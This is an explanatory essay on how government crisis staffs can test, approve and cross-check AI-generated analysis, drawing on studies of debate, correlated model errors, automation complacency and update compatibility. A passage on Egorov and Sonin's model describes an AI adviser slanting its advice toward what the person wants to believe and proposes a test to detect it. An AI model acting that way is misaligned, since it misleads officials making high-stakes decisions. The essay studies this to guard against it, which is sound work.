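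Questions about stories have clear answers and rarely provoke strong feelings. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) instead had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points compared with a single AI adviser. It helped people with mainstream beliefs more than skeptics, so an official with a firm and mistaken view might benefit less than the average participant.

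Newer evidence on single advisers shows why an opposing adviser could be useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people already confident of the truth. But in a survey of the topics, people gave only 21 percent of their first answers with at least 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of those were wrong, so only about 12 percent of answers were both that confident and correct. An official who asks for analysis is usually unsure, and so has little protection against a persuasive adviser who is wrong.

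A crisis staff could try a single round of debate in about five minutes. In Khan and colleagues' format, a round adds at most 300 words, which the judge can read in about 75 seconds, and an AI model can write its share in less than a minute. Annotators averaged at least nine minutes per judgment across all the methods (over a thousand hours for 6,476 judgments), but some of this time was probably unnecessary, because letting people question the debaters did not improve accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three.

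Somebody still has to choose the two answers that the AI systems defend. If one system argues that the ship is carrying centrifuge parts and the other argues that it is carrying rocket parts, the judge may never consider aircraft parts. Asking each system for its own answer before assigning sides would reduce this risk.

### What agreement is worth

Two AI systems may also agree when nobody has told them what to argue. In the ship example, the first system flagged 450 guilty ships and 475 innocent ones, so the probability that a warning was true was about 49 percent. Suppose a second system examines the same 925 ships with the same hit rate (90 percent) and false-alarm rate (5 percent), and its mistakes are independent of the first system's.

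The second system warns of 405 of the 450 guilty ships and about 24 of the 475 innocent ones. When both systems warn, the probability that the threat is real is therefore 405 out of 429, or about 94 percent, well above the 62.5 percent needed for boarding.

Now suppose the second system is a near copy of the first, repeating 95 percent of its true warnings and 80 percent of its false ones. Both systems then warn about roughly 428 guilty ships and 380 innocent ones, so a ship flagged by both has only about a 53 percent chance of being guilty. These rates are illustrative, like the others in the example.

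| Second system | Probability if it also warns | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 9% |
| Near copy | 53% | 19% |

The official should not board even if the near copy agrees. Its disagreement is more informative, since it cuts the probability from 49 to 19 percent, but 49 percent was already too low to justify boarding. Consulting the near copy therefore never changes the decision. If it repeats 95 percent of true warnings, its agreement justifies boarding only if it repeats fewer than about 54 percent of false ones.

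Adding more near copies of the first system doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that three-quarters of its false alarms come from a cause that affects every copy, such as a misleading pattern in shared training data. Even if a hundred copies agree, the probability that the alarm is real can't rise above about 56 percent. Head Topics calls this danger "synthetic consensus". The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services could reach the same conclusion in separate assessments that all relied on the same few AI models.

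### How alike AI systems' mistakes are

Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

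The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the near copy's 80 percent. If the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60 percent of that half, it repeats 30 percent of the first model's mistakes. Some matches may also occur simply because one wrong option is closer to the truth than the others.

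Models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also accounts for right answers and the models' stated probabilities, and they too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that AI judges favored models similar to themselves, which is a reason not to let a model similar to one debater judge a debate. Better models are wrong less often, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than their individual accuracy suggests.

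Some mistakes that AI systems share come from the historical record they are trained on. In 1962, CIA analysts who had gone 38 days without spy-plane photographs of Cuba wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Lawfare's article argues that a system trained only on historical data would tend to make this kind of error. Systems from two different developers could easily both make it.

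Yet models from different developers can interpret the same document quite differently. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, gave commercial models the same instructions and scoring guide and had them score 91 policies on five dimensions, such as national security and civil rights. They then repeated the test on 883 more documents. Grok typically put more than 70 percent of its weight on one dimension, and more than 80 percent over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy.

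One of the documents was a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. All three chatbots initially described it as a national security document. When the researchers gave them a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, but Grok still treated it mainly as an export control. An official who asked only for a summary would have seen all three agree and had no reason to look further.

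Carvão and colleagues caution that their study cannot separate the effects of training, product design and ordinary variation between runs, and that updates could change the pattern. Their results are compatible with those on shared errors, because Kim's team studied questions with one right answer and Carvão's team studied how much emphasis models give different themes. Two systems could both treat the same false claim about a cargo as true and still differ on whether the report is mainly about smuggling or diplomacy. Changing vendors may therefore reveal an overlooked theme more reliably than it corrects a shared factual mistake.

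### What a useful second opinion needs

The second AI system should come from a different developer than the first. This removes one known source of similar errors, though it doesn't guarantee independence. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies should make this possible on classified networks. An agency can measure how much independence it gains by checking what share of the first system's past false alarms the second one repeats. It would need about 100 known false alarms to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points.

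A second opinion can help even more when it draws on separate evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who each begin with a 5 percent estimate that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40 percent. Neither has the other's evidence. If the two clues are independent, combining them with Bayes' theorem gives about 84 percent, compared with 35 percent from averaging the two estimates. If both analysts had seen the same clue, the second estimate would have added little.

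An official should check which sources each system used as well as what it concluded. Giving the second system satellite images or port records may be more useful than giving it the same file as the first.

The second system should also answer before it sees the first analysis. Otherwise the first answer may influence the second, as it does with people. But a critic can't attack an analysis without reading it. Asking for a fresh answer first, and a critique afterwards, satisfies both needs. With illustrative times, a staff could do it in 25 minutes:

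1. Give the second system the question and the raw sources, but not the first analysis (5 minutes).
2. Compare the two conclusions and the sources behind them (5 minutes).
3. Show the second system the first analysis, and ask for the one claim whose failure would most change the conclusion, with the evidence against it (5 minutes).
4. Have a person check that claim (10 minutes).

Limiting the critic to one decisive flaw saves time and reduces false objections. Suppose each mistaken objection has an independent 10 percent chance of looking convincing. If the critic raises ten against a correct analysis, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will look convincing.

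### The cost of false objections

An AI system told to find a flaw will usually report one, even when there is none. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI models to criticize code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

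Kenton and colleagues' experiments show that an opponent can lead judges to reject a right answer. In one version, an AI system argued for the answer it had chosen. With no opponent, judges accepted its choice about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. An opponent helped them catch many more of the wrong choices but also led them to reject some right ones. On questions about a text that only the AI systems had read, the system's choice was right 88 percent of the time. Adding an opponent could therefore improve overall accuracy only if the share of wrong choices caught rose by more than seven times as much as the share of right choices rejected. It didn't, and judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

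A false objection does most harm when the original analysis is probably right. Suppose an AI critic objects to 90 percent of false warnings about ships and 40 percent of true ones, without causing delay. The official can drop every warning the critic objects to, or respond to an objection by making the quick check from the earlier example. The table gives the expected loss under each rule, using the same illustrative losses as before. The official boards the ship after any warning that the rule does not stop.

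| What the official does | Warning 49% likely to be true | Warning 89% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on every warning | 51 | 11 |
| Checks every warning | 21 | 13 |
| Drops warnings that draw an objection | 17 | 22 |
| Checks only warnings that draw an objection | 21 | 8 |

When about half the warnings are false, dropping those that draw an objection is the best choice in the table. When 89 percent are true, the same rule produces twice the loss of acting on every warning, because the critic objects to so many true ones. An objection lowers the probability that a warning is true only to 77 percent, which is still high enough to justify boarding. The official does best by checking the warnings that draw an objection and acting on the rest, assuming the check works as well on those warnings as on others.

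If there is no time for even a quick check, the official has to decide whether the objection alone is enough to stop the boarding. That depends on how often the critic objects to analyses that are right. An agency can measure this by giving the critic old analyses that proved correct and counting its objections.

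## Trust established before the crisis

Before a crisis, an agency has to test how many false objections its AI critic raises, because it won't have time during one. Officials can also settle much else about an AI system early. Advance approval means deciding what officials may rely on a system for, and recording that decision, while there is still time to test the system. Staff can then look up the answers during a crisis instead of arguing about them.

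### What an approval contains

An approval has six parts:

1. The types of question it covers. "Can we trust it on the Middle East?" is too broad to test, but "How many vehicles are in this satellite image?" isn't.
2. A test of each type, on scored forecasts or on past cases with known answers.
3. The confidence and corroboration that each kind of action requires. Putting an aircraft on standby needs less of both than a missile strike does.
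4. The post whose holder may waive a requirement. Naming a post rather than a person means that somebody always has the authority, even at night.
5. The approved version of the system, including its data sources, search tools and instructions.
6. Whatever withdraws the approval, such as an update, a serious error, the loss of a data source or an expiry date.

As with track records, an overall score is a poor substitute for separate ones. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the US Air Force's fellowship program, proposes weights for assessing how trustworthy language models are for military decision support. A weighted total can help an agency choose between products, but a commander who has just received a forecast of an attack needs to know how well the system forecasts attacks.

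No list can cover every crisis, but an agency can cover more of them by listing kinds of work, such as translating or counting vehicles, because the same work comes up in very different emergencies. If a question calls for work that isn't on the list, staff can still use the system's answer as a lead to investigate.

### An invented approval in a six-hour crisis

Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI system to watch for danger to its embassies and sets its thresholds with the formula from the ship example. All numbers are illustrative. The ministry assigns a loss of 40 to a needless evacuation and 60 to a failure to evacuate before an attack, so it should evacuate if the probability of an attack is above 40 percent. It assigns a loss of only 5 to putting aircraft on standby when they aren't needed and 45 to failing to do so when they are, so the threshold for standby is 10 percent.

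| Type of question | Test result | What the approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| What a cited report says | 490 of 500 quotations correct | Staff open only the citations that the conclusion depends on |
| Whether a city will come under attack within 48 hours | Well calibrated on 300 forecasts | Above 10 percent, put aircraft on standby. Above 40 percent, evacuate if a source the system did not use agrees |
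| How the host government would react to an evacuation | Too few cases to test | Nothing. The ministry asks the ambassador |

The head of the ministry's crisis center may waive the requirement for a second source, in writing, if waiting for one would mean missing the last flight, but nobody may waive the check that the system is the approved version.

At noon the system reports a 55 percent chance that a capital will come under attack within 48 hours. The last safe flight requires an order by 6 p.m., so decision-makers have six hours.

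| Task | Time without an approval | Time with one |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system on past crises | 5 hours | Done earlier |
| Agree on the probability and corroboration needed | 1 hour | Done earlier |
| Find out who may make an exception | 30 minutes | Done earlier |
| Confirm the version and that the approval covers the question | Not applicable | 10 minutes |
| Open the three citations that matter most | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
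| Get a report from an allied embassy | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Ask the ambassador about the host government | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total | 9 hours 30 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Without an approval, a ministry in a hurry would probably skip the testing. It could finish everything else in four and a half hours, but would act on the 55 percent without knowing how often the system's forecasts come true.

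The approval lets the ministry put aircraft on standby at 12:10, as soon as it has confirmed the version. By 12:40 the staff have opened the three citations and found that one report of troop movements is a year old. The system quoted it correctly, so the quotation tests would not have exposed the problem. The staff run the question again without that report and get 45 percent, still above the threshold. Diplomats at the allied embassy then say they saw tanks on the airport road that morning, and the ambassador expects the host government to let the flight leave. The minister orders the evacuation at about 3:20. If the second run had given 35 percent, the ministry would have kept the aircraft on standby and looked for more evidence.

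The remaining checks all concern the current case. A system that misquotes 2 percent of its sources has about a 6 percent chance of misquoting at least one of three, so the tests don't make it safe to skip opening those three sources. A test done last year also can't show what is on the airport road today. A rehearsal would show whether the staff can reach the allied embassy within two hours.

The written threshold also helps when officials are frightened or dread the embarrassment of leaving. Without it, they may decide how much evidence they need after they have seen how much they have. The ministry can waive the requirement, but somebody has to sign the waiver. If staff use the waiver in half of all cases, the ministry should reconsider the requirement.

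### What senior officials ask for

The best evidence on how senior officials receive AI-generated analysis comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a seven-month study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the study. Thirty analysts and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Another 16, all senior officials, worked through an imaginary threat to an election, using invented outputs from a plausible AI system.

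The 16 officials questioned the AI-derived intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They thought its output could justify an investigation, but not high-stakes action by itself, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time the AI had saved, which is a good reason to decide in advance which claims need corroboration.

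The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew the most led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide confidently. In a real crisis, the officials who drop out could include the one who knows the most about the country involved.

Hughes and colleagues propose two levels of approval. A formal accreditation program would set minimum standards for systems in areas such as robustness, security and known biases. Each organization would then approve a system for a specific problem, which is close to the approval in the embassy example. At the time of the study, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards or accreditation process for such systems.

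Participants in the study generally thought that most finished assessments need only tell senior readers that analysts used AI, since the analysts remain responsible for allowing for its errors. Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain assessment for everyone, technical detail for those who ask, and a short optional briefing just before a high-stakes decision. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the system's accuracy and its past consistency, and combine them into a single confidence rating.

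A single rating suits a reader with five minutes, but it can hide the reason for doubt. The official should ask someone else if the system is weak at this type of question, but needs a newer source if the system is good and the source is old. The assessment could include one more sentence identifying which problem applies.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The officials may have been more demanding than they would be reading a report alone late at night. Participants in the experiments on time pressure accepted wrong advice much more readily, though most were laypeople and the stakes were small. The study of officials also took place before chatbots were routine in government work.

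### What makes officers trust a system

Officers' trust in an AI technology depends partly on features that can be recorded in an approval. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large fictional war, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, so he could estimate each one's effect on trust separately.

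On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 when the technology had moderate precision and 0.70 when it had maximum precision. Trust was 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Harm to civilians had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, although officials often cite such competition as a reason to move faster.

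International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as the 0.11 gained by going from moderate to maximum precision. Regulation may well make a technology safer, but it is little evidence that today's report on a particular city is right. Official approval could therefore make officers trust a system more than its test results justify, so the approval should include those results.

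The survey is weaker evidence about AI-generated analysis than its title suggests. The officers rated a military technology, which might be a sensor or a weapon, and none of them read a written assessment. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's Brookings article on what appears to be the same survey, describes it as a study of officers' willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the attitudes probably carry over to strategic decisions, because senior officers have to connect those decisions to the battlefield. The descriptions of the technology also included how many civilians and soldiers had died or survived as a result of its use, which nobody knows when deciding whether to rely on it. Lushenko also points out that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis.

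### Advice that suits the leader

A system may also be less accurate for some readers than for others. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyze a mathematical model in which an AI system knows more than the person it advises. The system's goal combines accuracy with how well off the person feels, so it has an incentive to shift its advice toward what the person would like to believe.

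A person who knows about the shift can correct for its predictable part but still learns less from the reports. Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance of an attack in one case and 80 percent in another, and a minister would like an excuse to evacuate. The system might shift these to 70 and 85 percent. A minister who knew the exact shift could work back to the original numbers. But the reports are 15 points apart instead of 40, so a few points of random variation between runs could make the cases hard to tell apart.

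In the model, the distortion matters most when what people want conflicts with what they already believe, as when a minister hopes a city is safe but expects an attack. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice. If that holds for real systems, the leader who knows least about a crisis, and so most needs help, will get the least reliable advice.

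Egorov and Sonin's model concerns individuals seeking political advice and does not show that any AI system used by a government behaves this way, but it suggests a test to run before approving one. They show that varying people's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how closely the advice follows the facts, even when the tester can't change the facts. An agency could give the system each of 50 old cases four times, once for each combination of whether the minister favors evacuation and whether the minister expects an attack. If the probability it gives moves by ten points when only the preference changes, the agency should remove such preferences from its prompts or reject the system.

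### When a good record weakens the checks

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less assurance as they grow used to AI, and suggest that the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. That would be sensible if the officials had seen evidence that the system was accurate. Familiarity alone is not evidence of accuracy, and it can make people worse at noticing when a system fails.

People can monitor automation less closely when it has been consistently reliable, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people carry out several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and rose and fell for others. The first group noticed only about a third of the automation's failures, while the second noticed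 about four-fifths. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. People were very good at monitoring the system when that was their only task.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice or training doesn't remove it. The review traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention among competing tasks, which crisis staffs nearly always have.

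An approval can therefore weaken the checks it leaves in place. Suppose a system misquotes its source in 2 percent of quotations and a new checker catches 90 percent of those mistakes, so 0.2 percent of quotations are wrong and uncaught. A year later, the system misquotes only 1 percent of the time, but the checker, after rarely finding anything wrong, now catches only 30 percent of the mistakes. Uncaught mistakes have risen to 0.7 percent of quotations.

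The simulator results suggest that the checker should have no other job during the crisis. An agency can also test its checkers by planting errors. Airport security services add images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. An intelligence agency could similarly insert altered quotations into drafts and remove them before anyone outside the checking team sees them. If a checker found 18 of 20 planted errors in the spring and 9 of 20 in the autumn, the agency would know that the check behind its approval had become less reliable. The effect of this adapted method on checkers of AI-generated analysis would also need testing.

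### When an update breaks what users have learned

Even users who avoid complacency and learn where a system goes wrong can trust it too much after an update, because the update can change which cases it gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to the hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting it for them.

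In one experiment, paid online workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with help from an AI assistant whose recommendations were right 80 percent of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could get the true answer instead, but then they earned nothing for that object. Accepting every recommendation also earned nothing on average (0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0), so workers could profit only by learning which objects the assistant got wrong, such as blue squares.

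Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it did introduce new kinds, they did worse than workers whose assistant had not improved. The payments help explain why. A worker who accepts every recommendation from the improved assistant earns an average of 1 cent per object, while a worker who knows exactly when the old assistant fails earns 3.2 cents.

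Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases both systems get right / cases the old system got right

Suppose an old system makes 20 errors in 100 forecasts, all about coastal cities, and the staff have learned to check every coastal forecast. Its replacement makes 15 errors on the same forecasts, but 10 of them are about inland cities. The new system is right on 70 of the 80 forecasts the old one got right, a seemingly high compatibility of 87.5 percent. But if the staff keep checking only coastal forecasts and catch every error in them, the number of errors that get through rises from zero to 10 after the update.

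Real updates can be much less compatible than that. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better overall, but their compatibility with the earlier ones ranged from 40 to 76 percent.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors. If L is the usual measure of a model's errors, D is the same measure counted only on cases the old model got right, and λ sets the size of the penalty, the developer minimizes:

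L + λD

This made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy. An agency that buys a commercial chatbot usually can't change how the company trains it, but it can run the old and new versions on its own test cases and show staff where the new errors are.

The workers in the experiment learned after every round whether the assistant had been right, and their results stabilized again after the update. Officials may wait months to learn whether a forecast was right, so they could take far longer to adjust. But a chatbot's errors may never have followed a rule as simple as "blue squares", in which case its users have less to unlearn.

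Freezing the approved version avoids this problem only temporarily. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which the performance of machine-learning models deteriorated over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data became less like the training data. An approval therefore needs an expiry date even if nobody changes the system. Retesting the system every six months, for instance, would limit how long a deterioration could go unnoticed.

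### Adopting AI early or in a hurry

All this preparation assumes that an agency already has the system. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government should adopt AI steadily now, so that it can respond to dangers that AI creates, keep democratic oversight effective, and avoid having to rush adoption after a shock. In the embassy example, a ministry that bought its system on the morning of the crisis would have no test results, no agreed thresholds and no staff who knew the system's weaknesses, but would be under great pressure to use it.

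Forethought favors measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical experts and modernizing how agencies manage data. It also calls for testing AI before agencies use it in high-stakes areas. In case adoption comes late and is rushed, it suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice, along with a few simple safeguards. Forethought made these proposals out of concern that government was adopting AI too slowly. The Pentagon has since given more than a million people access to AI within months, so parts of the government may already be rushing even without a shock.

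One objection to early adoption is that it creates dependence. An agency that can't do its work without AI may be reluctant to support restrictions on AI companies, because those restrictions would hurt it too. A possible reply is that a government without its own expertise would depend on those companies even more, since it could not judge their claims. That is a good argument for employing people who can test AI systems, but a weaker one for building those systems into every office's daily work, which a government can postpone while its testers learn.

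Dependence also gives the supplier power over the agency. Once thousands of staff have learned to use a product, and approving it has taken months of testing, the agency will put up with higher prices or worse service before it changes supplier. Advance approval makes this worse, because a new product needs new tests. The government has a better chance of getting protective terms if it buys early, while several companies are competing. The contract could require the company to keep the approved version running for a year and give notice of any change. The agency could also approve a second company's system for its most important questions, and keep a written procedure for working without either system.

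The government also has to approve outside emergency teams and their tools before it can use them. An outside team may arrive with an excellent system and then spend the first days of a crisis waiting for security clearances, a contract and access to data. Developing the tool sooner doesn't shorten that wait. The government can shorten it by clearing the experts in advance, signing a contract that takes effect when needed, and testing the team's system on the government's past cases. It then has to repeat the tests whenever the team changes the system, just as it would for a system of its own.
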